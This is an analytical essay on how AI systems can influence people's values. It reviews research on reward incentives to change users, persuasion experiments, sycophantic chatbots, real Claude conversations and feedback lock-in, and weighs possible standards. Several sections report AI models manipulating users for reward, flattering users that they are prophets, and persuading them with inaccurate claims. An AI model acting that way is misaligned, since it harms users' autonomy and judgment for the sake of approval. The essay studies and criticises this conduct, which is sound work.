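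This is because the system loses a limited number of points by changing her but keeps gaining points for as long as it keeps counting. If changing her loses the system 1,000 points and she then gives half a point more per step, it recovers the loss after 2,000 steps. Bob's change is reversible, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the system can get the same result by showing him a conspiracy theory at every step. The condition is worryingly easy to meet, since the system only needs to be able to turn the person into someone easier to please. But the theorem is about the *best* policy, and a system that learns by trial and error may never find it.

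Keeping the horizon short would have protected Bob from a system that planned two steps ahead, but some influence raises the system's reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a good response at first but leaves users disillusioned with everything the system recommends. Suppose a trusting user scores clickbait at 3 and a decent article at 2, but scores everything at 1 after any clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, compared with 6 for three decent articles, so a longer horizon helps. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Yet the best three-step plan is two decent articles followed by clickbait, which scores 7, because the plan ends before the user's disillusionment lowers any scores.

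Lengthening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence people and then remove it. In another of their examples, a system earns 1 point per step for leaving someone alone. Influencing him earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, and keeps falling by 1 each step as the effect weakens. Influence earns more in total only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. When many kinds of influence are available, each with its own range, no single horizon is likely to remove the incentive for all of them.

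### Eight objectives and how each fails

Since changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues consider changing what the system maximizes. They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count. Besides Bob and clickbait, they use an example adapted from Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI assistant could give him the push he needs to become one, but he would then dislike the life.

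| Objective | Whose scores count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, added up | Converts Bob if the system plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final reward | The last self's, applied to every step | Converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The first self's, applied to every step | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one; makes Derek a poet |
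| Natural-shifts reward | Those of the selves the person would have had without the system | Can't help people do better than they would have done alone; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but only for policies that leave the course of her values unchanged | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current self's, for the next step only | Chooses clickbait; can't plan |
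| Privileged reward | Those of one self whom the designers consider correct | Designers must choose that self; the system may still push the person away from those values |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Often permits nothing but inaction |

A system that optimises initial reward judges everything by the person's original scores, so it has no incentive to change their preferences just to get higher scores. It can still do harm, because the original scores can favour things that change the person. Derek initially gives poetry a high score, so the system pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he scores it −10 at every step once he is living that life. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the system will draw him back to his theories whenever he begins to doubt them. Recording his preferences again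 later may not fix this lock-in, because the system will have kept them the same.

Current chatbots are exposed to the problems with final reward because companies train them partly on the judgments of people who compare answers after reading them. An answer can therefore score well by changing the reader's standards or by flattering her. Such training also resembles myopic reward because it often treats each answer separately. Carroll and colleagues stress that these comparisons to final and myopic reward depend on simplifications.

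ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, meaning that every self the person could become must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. "Pareto" means that no other policy that passes this test is better for one of those selves and at least as good for the rest. The system may still change people within these limits, but it can't convert Bob, because the original Bob objects, or nudge Diana, because the tired Diana objects. The rule protects bad starting points as well as good ones, as did the veto that Armstrong's commenter gave a person's earlier self.

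Unanimity can also permit influence that looks objectionable. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. All of Charlie's possible selves think two units are better than one, so ParetoUD recommends frightening him. At first he scores his life at −1 a day, because he misses his target. Once frightened, he scores it at −5, partly because he is anxious. So each self can approve a policy that leaves the person less satisfied with his life, because each judges his whole life by its own standard.

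Three of the objectives, natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, compare a policy with doing nothing. This makes sense for a personal trainer, who can stay quiet. But a video platform has to show its videos in some order, and any order will affect people, so someone has to choose which order to treat as neutral.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either judge for themselves which influence is good or accept systems that seldom act. Making that judgment seems unavoidable for some products, such as therapy chatbots, because nobody would want one that left its users exactly as they would have been without it.

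### How far AI can persuade people

An incentive to change people matters only if AI systems can do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

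To test the AI against strong human persuaders, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control conversation, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically clear improvement. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

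The fourth experiment measured an action by letting each of 2,888 participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The researchers compared the AI with professional canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control conversation, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

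In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions a second time, five to ten months after their conversation.

| Persuader | What changed | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Policy opinion, out of 100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | Policy opinion, out of 100 | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |
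| AI | Donation, out of £1 | 21.3 pence | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Canvassers | Donation, out of £1 | 6.6 pence | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |

About a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions survived, which is small but impressive for a short text conversation many months earlier. Many people now talk to chatbots every day, so it matters a great deal whether these remaining effects add up. If each conversation left a two-point shift and nothing undid it, ten conversations would move someone by 20 points. The experiments did not test this, and outside a study people also hear opposing views.

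None of the four experiments measured values. The evidence about why the AI was persuasive also suggests that it mostly changed people's beliefs. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Like the university applicant, participants may have changed their minds without changing their values. For example, someone may donate because she has learned what a small donation can do, not because she has come to care more about children.

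The AI's claims were not reliable, and their accuracy made little difference to how persuasive they were. Participants were also bad at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that the persuader had made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is a bad sign by Carlsmith and Shulman's test, because the AI's success depended more on how much it said than on whether it was true. The experiment doesn't show that the AI could have persuaded people of any position, because the debaters chose positions they thought would be easy to defend and nobody had to argue the opposite side.

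### Flattering chatbots

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated its answers more highly. The same year, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments with 3,285 participants. Short political conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect.

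These experiments measured opinions and intentions around the time of the conversation, so they don't show how long the effects last or that anyone's values changed. Someone who no longer wants to apologise to her sister may love her as much as ever but believe that she has nothing to apologise for. Still, if she hears this often enough, she might stop caring what her sister thinks.

If people prefer flattering answers and companies train chatbots on those preferences, the training will favour flattery unless something else in it discourages flattery.

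### A million and a half real conversations

Experiments show what can happen under conditions that researchers arrange. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. To protect privacy, an AI model read and classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is a rather lenient standard.

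Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion. A conversation might give the user false beliefs, lead her to value judgments that don't fit her own values, or lead her to act against those values. Because they usually couldn't see what users did next, they mainly counted conversations with the potential for distortion. For value judgments, these were conversations in which the user handed moral questions over to the chatbot. A severe case would be a user who told it that she trusted only its ethical guidance.

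Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

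In some of the worst examples, Claude flattered users by agreeing that they were prophets or the victims of elaborate plots, and the claims typically grew as the conversation went on. Elsewhere, it called users' partners or relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that distortion had actually occurred. They found it for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, for actions in 0.018 per cent, and for value judgments in none. In the action cases, some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

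This is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, partly because the researchers saw single conversations and did not follow users over time. A more serious problem is that they relied on signs such as regret. These signs can show that someone acted out of character, but a thorough enough change in values would remove them. If Elsa thanked the cult for opening her ears, for example, this method would count the conversation as harmless.

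To find people whose values changed after using a chatbot, researchers would have to record what participants cared about beforehand, follow them for months and compare them with similar people who did not use it. Even then, they would know only that the participants' values had changed, and would need a further argument to decide whether the change was legitimate.

The study also supports the concern about incentives. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Between late 2024 and late 2025, such conversations also became a larger share of those that received feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though it may be that different people were giving feedback. They also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it sometimes gave higher scores to the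 answers with more potential for distortion. So companies can't assume that these scores will offset the incentive created by users' approval.

### When models learn from the people they influence

Companies train new models partly on what people write and which answers people prefer. If earlier models have influenced those people, the new models will pick up some of that influence and pass it on. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could lock a whole population into its current beliefs, including false ones.

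In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own observations, which contain random errors, and tells an AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's reports and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice and becomes too confident. She then reports her updated belief to the AI, which passes her excess confidence on to everyone else.

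Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI. A weight of 1 means trusting a report as much as one's own evidence. Each trip around the loop multiplies the influence of existing opinions by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and the group's estimate approaches the truth. Above 1, the echoes grow and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong estimate. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 reach the threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the number is 1.1, an early opinion counts for nearly 14,000 times as much after 100 loops as it did at first. New observations arrive only at a steady rate, so they can't correct the error.

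The theorem is less alarming than it looks, because it doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. If the early observations were good, the group's final estimate might be very close to the truth. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to trust each voice less as a group gets larger, that people can check facts, and that models learn from sources other than their users. But people can't check a value by measuring something, so in ethics they may find it harder to notice when they are only hearing their own opinions repeated back to them. A society might then mistake its growing agreement for a sign that reflection was working.

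The researchers also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. It played 100 people with opinions on controversial questions, such as whether a falling population would be good for future generations, and an authority who summarized those opinions and announced the summary. On one question, opinions started clustered around two opposing positions and were almost identical after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can work through ordinary language as well as numbers. But the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

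Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After OpenAI released new versions, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In some cases, though, variety increased over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models.

The study measured the concepts in people's messages, which are only loosely connected to their beliefs and even more loosely to their values. A person who used to ask a chatbot about poetry and now asks only about spreadsheets adds to the loss of variety, but may love poetry as much as before. The evidence about recommender systems like Finley's is no clearer. According to Qiu and colleagues, some studies find that these systems trap people in echo chambers, others find the opposite, and systematic reviews are inconclusive.

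## Standards for AI influence on values

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

The assistant will affect Alice whatever it does. If it refuses, she may come to want burgers less, or more. If it places the order, it makes the next one a little easier, and people often come to like what they are used to doing. Even asking whether she is sure might change her mind.

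In a second version of the story, the assistant's designers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than urging her to eat well. So it reassures her and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

In the first version, Alice's values may not have changed at all. She may have a passing craving, she may have had good news from her doctor, or she may have decided that she cares more about enjoying food than about living longer. Only the last is a fundamental value change, but she could make the same request in all three cases.

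### Avoiding influence altogether

A cautious designer might want the assistant to leave Alice's values exactly as they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues likewise define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. But doing nothing is not neutral when Alice asks for a burger, because it amounts to refusing, which is what the earlier Alice wanted. ParetoUD requires every possible self to rate a policy at least as highly as inaction, so it rules out placing the order, because the earlier Alice objects.

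A ban on influence would also prevent the assistant from doing what Alice first asked. She wanted help eating better, and suggesting good recipes until she came to like vegetables would change her preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing that all of a person's selves would welcome, designers should ask whether to build it at all. That may be right for some products, but it seems too strict for a shopping assistant that occasionally gets conflicting instructions. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without any theory of how to help someone who is changing.

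### Asking Alice how she wants to change

Another approach is to let Alice decide which influences are acceptable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences from preference-change preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as Alice's wish to stop wanting fast food. A preference-change preference concerns how her preferences form. For instance, she might be happy for the assistant to show her evidence or refuse her orders, but not to shame or trick her.

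The soothing clearly fails this standard, because Alice would have objected to it if anyone had asked her at the start. Franklin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence interferes with a person's autonomy because she can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. Alice now probably thinks she has simply become more relaxed about food. She doesn't know that her assistant's training rewarded it for relaxing her.

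The request for a burger is harder. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. If Alice gave the instruction idly after reading a magazine, and now wants to share a burger with a friend she hasn't seen for ten years, she should probably get the burger. If she gave it after a heart attack and is now just bored, the assistant has more reason to follow it. But an assistant that compares the strength of her resolve and her craving when she orders will nearly always favor the craving, because she orders when she is hungry and her resolve is strongest in the doctor's waiting room.

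It would be better to ask Alice at the outset how she may cancel the instruction. She might choose a one-day delay, which gives a craving time to pass but lets a real change of mind take effect. Behavioural scientists use "sludge" for obstacles that work against a person's interests, such as awkward menus that discourage customers from cancelling a subscription. A delay that Alice chose for herself isn't sludge. It also matters that she can still walk to a restaurant. If the assistant controlled all her shopping and payments, holding her to an old instruction would be more like confining her.

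Unfortunately, the assistant could start by changing Alice's preferences about how to change, like Zinke's preference adjustment machine. The designers could prevent this by holding it to her original answers, but she needs some way to revise those answers or they will bind her forever. When to ask her isn't a neutral choice either. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, so a rule that trusts only the answers Alice gives when calm already favors one view of which preferences are truly hers.

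### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers should stop treating a person's preferences as the target. An AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its role, as a good nurse meets the standards of nursing. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. When the user faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognizes that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, lets those values develop without manipulating her, and respects other people's values.

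This is already partly current practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who compare chatbots' answers for training usually judge them by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than simply reporting which answer they would want for themselves.

A good human assistant would remind Alice of her instruction and ask what had changed. If her doctor had given her good news, the assistant would place the order. If she admitted to a craving, he might suggest waiting until tomorrow. If she had thought about it carefully and decided that pleasure mattered more to her than a longer life, he would respect that. This approach handles these cases better than any rule that looks only at her scores.

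It is less helpful if Alice insists without giving a reason. Giving priority to her values favours refusing to order the burger, while respecting her choices favours ordering it. I expect most human assistants would order it, since she is an adult and one burger does little harm, but another assistant could reasonably refuse for a day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the exact standards for society to decide. They also say that a good assistant allows values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but the dispute is about which ways are acceptable.

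Good standards may not help much if the assistant's training rewards something else. Suppose it gets 10 points for fulfilling an order and 4 for helping Alice resist one. Even if it does both tasks well, it gets more points if she cancels her old instruction, so it has an incentive to persuade her to cancel.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a way to remove this incentive. The assistant would rank outcomes only within a single sequence of instructions and have no preference between sequences. It would then try to do a good job of ordering food when Alice asked for it, and of refusing when she asked for help resisting, without trying to influence which she asked for. They admit that it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

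### Limits on how preferences form

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want designers to govern how preferences form. They divide a person's preferences into four layers. Alice's might include an immediate want (a burger), a practical goal (lowering her blood pressure), an identity (someone who keeps her resolutions) and an abstract value (security). They think the system should try to improve her well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints, on which the soothing assistant does surprisingly well.

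| Constraint | What the system must do | Does soothing Alice pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between her layers of preference low | Yes, once she stops worrying |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her satisfied with what happened, judged by her final preferences | Yes |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to what they would have been under a comparison policy | Depends on the limits |
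| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate | Yes, if the reassurance is accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when her preferences are unclear | Doubtful, since bad health narrows them |

Inner coherence even favours soothing over honest warnings, because warnings prolong the conflict. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a longer period, not just at the end. This would give the earlier Alice a say, but she and the later Alice would still disagree.

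The limit on influence therefore has to provide most of the protection. Suppose that Alice's concern for her health would stay at 80 out of 100 without the assistant, and that the soothing lowers it by 3 points a week. The gap is 3 points after one week and 6 after two. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the gap at any time and the running total of the weekly gaps. If the caps are 20 and 100, the assistant exceeds the first in week seven, when the gap reaches 21, and the second in week eight, when the total reaches 108.

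Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on the gap to limit the *speed* of change, but a drop of 19 points in a single day would satisfy it. The running total grows for as long as a change lasts, even if the change is welcome. If the assistant raised Alice's concern by 5 points in the first week, at her request, and it stayed there, the total would pass 100 in week 21.

The comparison policy also matters. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a system with a human tutor. If we compare Alice's assistant with a dietitian who would have raised her concern to 95, and the assistant leaves it at 80, it is 15 points away even though it hasn't influenced her. Kanwal and Tran concede that a policy of not intervening is the wrong comparison when someone is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. They also accept that their five constraints aren't the only reasonable ones.

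The constraints are more useful as a list of things to monitor than as a definition of legitimate influence. Kanwal and Tran also helpfully separate the system's choices from the way its designers present them. If the app opens with photographs of burgers, the designers have influenced Alice before the AI has chosen anything.

### What companies and the law require

Some AI companies publish rules for how their systems should treat users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and behaviour the company wants its chatbot to have. Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. The company calls flattery, manipulation and "enabling unhealthy patterns" corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing disrespectful.

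By these standards, the assistant should neither soothe Alice into unhealthy eating nor lecture her about it. It is less clear whether it should order the burger. When Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug in her code, Anthropic wants it to voice its concerns and then do as she asks. That suggests ordering the burger, but Alice's earlier instruction was also a decision about her own life. We could ask what she would endorse on reflection, but we would again have to decide which Alice does the reflecting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, and researchers have found real conversations in which it flattered users.

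OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for how the company's models behave. An early version included the default rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would stop an assistant from talking Alice out of the burger, even though she had asked for that help. When OpenAI presented a version released in February 2025, it said its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" but should also try to understand a user's goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. This suits Alice better, because the assistant could remind her of her own goal without imposing someone else's.

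Companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like, but the European Union's AI Act is law, and the prohibitions in its Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. In the 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues quote, the clause on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques.

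Article 5 might well apply if Alice's assistant lied to her about her blood tests and she became seriously ill, but it would be much harder to apply if the assistant told her only comforting truths. The ban concerns distorted decisions and harm, so a system could change what she values without violating the ban.

Banning manipulation also doesn't define good influence. A nutritionist and a gourmet can agree that nobody should trick Alice but disagree about whether she should learn to love lentils. An assistant could obey every ban and still be no use to her. Anthropic goes further than a ban by including "supporting a person's growth" among the signs of real care, but people disagree about which changes count as growth. This seems a good reason for the law to focus on forbidding the worst influence. A government that defined good influence in law would be choosing values for everyone, whereas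 Alice can choose between assistants with different ideas of how to help her.

### Help with moral reflection

Suppose Alice's interest in food leads her to ask whether she should eat beef at all. An assistant could tell her how cattle live and die, present arguments she has never heard, and point out that she would be appalled if anyone treated her dog that way. It could do this patiently, even at hours when no philosopher is available. Correct information can matter a good deal. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' preferences about education rested partly on false folk theories, and that correcting those beliefs changed the preferences.

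Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss formal systems that could help to organize such arguments. In one kind, a program records which arguments attack which others and works out which sets of arguments someone could consistently defend. Alice might start with two arguments that attack each other:

- Eating beef is fine because it is a harmless pleasure.
- Eating beef is wrong because it makes cattle suffer.

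The program finds two defensible positions, one for each argument. Alice then adds that the cattle on her local farm don't suffer, which attacks the second argument. Nothing attacks her claim, so the program finds only one defensible position, in favour of eating the farm's beef. But if someone then points out that the farm pays its own inspectors, her claim is defeated and the program again finds both positions defensible.

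A program that had stopped one argument earlier would have reported to Alice that the matter was settled. So whoever decides which arguments to include, which ones attack which, and when to stop partly decides the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend keeping every defensible position in view to avoid dogmatism. This helps, but the program still can't consider an argument that nobody entered.

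The designer's choices can also be less visible. A writer in Lawfare asks whose ethics Anthropic's constitution contains, and describes its emphasis on individual privacy, autonomy and well-being as strongly Western. An assistant with these values might begin by asking Alice what matters to her, while someone from a different tradition might begin with what her family or religion expects. Both starting points are reasonable, but they could lead her to different conclusions.

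Alice might also stop reflecting and just ask the assistant for the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the worry that people could hand over their moral and political autonomy to machines. An assistant could reduce this risk by asking Alice for her own view and reasons before offering any arguments. This would irritate her if she wanted help with a shopping list, but it is appropriate here because she has asked how to live.

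### One adviser for millions of people

Even an influence that is harmless to Alice could matter if the same assistant advises millions of people. Suppose a million people ask for advice about eating beef, and each conversation moves the person's opinion by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If they ask a million different friends, who are equally likely to push either way, average opinion hardly moves because the shifts nearly cancel out. If they all ask one assistant that always pushes in the same direction, average opinion moves by 2 points.

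That alone wouldn't make people more alike, because everyone would have moved together. They would become more alike if the assistant drew them all towards a single view. If each conversation moved people a tenth of the remaining distance to that view, the differences between them would shrink to 35 per cent of their original size after ten conversations, and to 12 per cent after twenty. An assistant could do this while trying to be fair. For example, if it always gave people the best arguments against what they already believed, it might draw everyone towards the middle.

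There is some evidence that AI reduces variety, though none of it concerns values. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which recommender systems led people to consume more similar things without making them more satisfied. They also cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work less diverse overall. If values narrowed in the same way, we could lose goods that survive only because different people care about different things.

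Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed for its particular use, to a single system that serves humanity's combined preferences. Alice could then discuss beef with one assistant that reasons as a utilitarian and another that draws on Buddhist teaching. This would preserve more variety if the assistants gave different advice, but they might not if companies trained them on the same writing and tuned them to please the same kinds of people. People might also choose whichever assistant already agreed with them, which would protect variety but wouldn't help them reflect.

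### The defence from teaching and therapy

People already try to change each other's values, often with general approval. A teacher hopes her pupils will come to love poetry, and a therapist may help a patient with anorexia stop wanting to starve. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns treat the desire to smoke as a legitimate target for change. If a dietitian may help a client want different food, it is hard to see why an AI system must never do so.

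This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all AI influence is illegitimate. The comparison works best when Alice has chosen a system for this purpose and knows what it is trying to do. It works less well for a general assistant she got to manage her calendar, which gradually changes how she feels about food, friends and religion. Therapy normally ends and pupils leave school, but she may use the assistant every day for the rest of her life.

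Professional standards also restrain teachers and therapists. A therapist has a financial interest in keeping her clients, as an AI company does in keeping its users, but she can lose her licence if she exploits them. Carroll and colleagues expect commercial pressures on AI companies to often conflict with users' well-being. Licensing and outside inspection could bring these companies closer to the accountability that therapists face.

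The problem of scale is harder to fix. One teacher's odd opinions reach a few dozen pupils a year, and other teachers will probably contradict them. A national curriculum reaches millions of children, but people can read it, argue about it and vote for politicians who promise to change it. An assistant's conversations are private and differ from person to person, so the public may not notice if it is pushing everyone the same way.

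Professional standards can also be badly wrong. In the 1960s, some psychiatrists and psychologists gave gay men electric shocks or drugs that made them sick, to try to make them attracted to women. Many of the patients had asked for the treatment, so it was consistent with both their meta-preferences and the standards many practitioners then accepted. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973, partly because gay activists and dissenting psychiatrists had rejected those standards. If most people had been taking advice from one AI assistant that followed those standards, fewer people might have objected.
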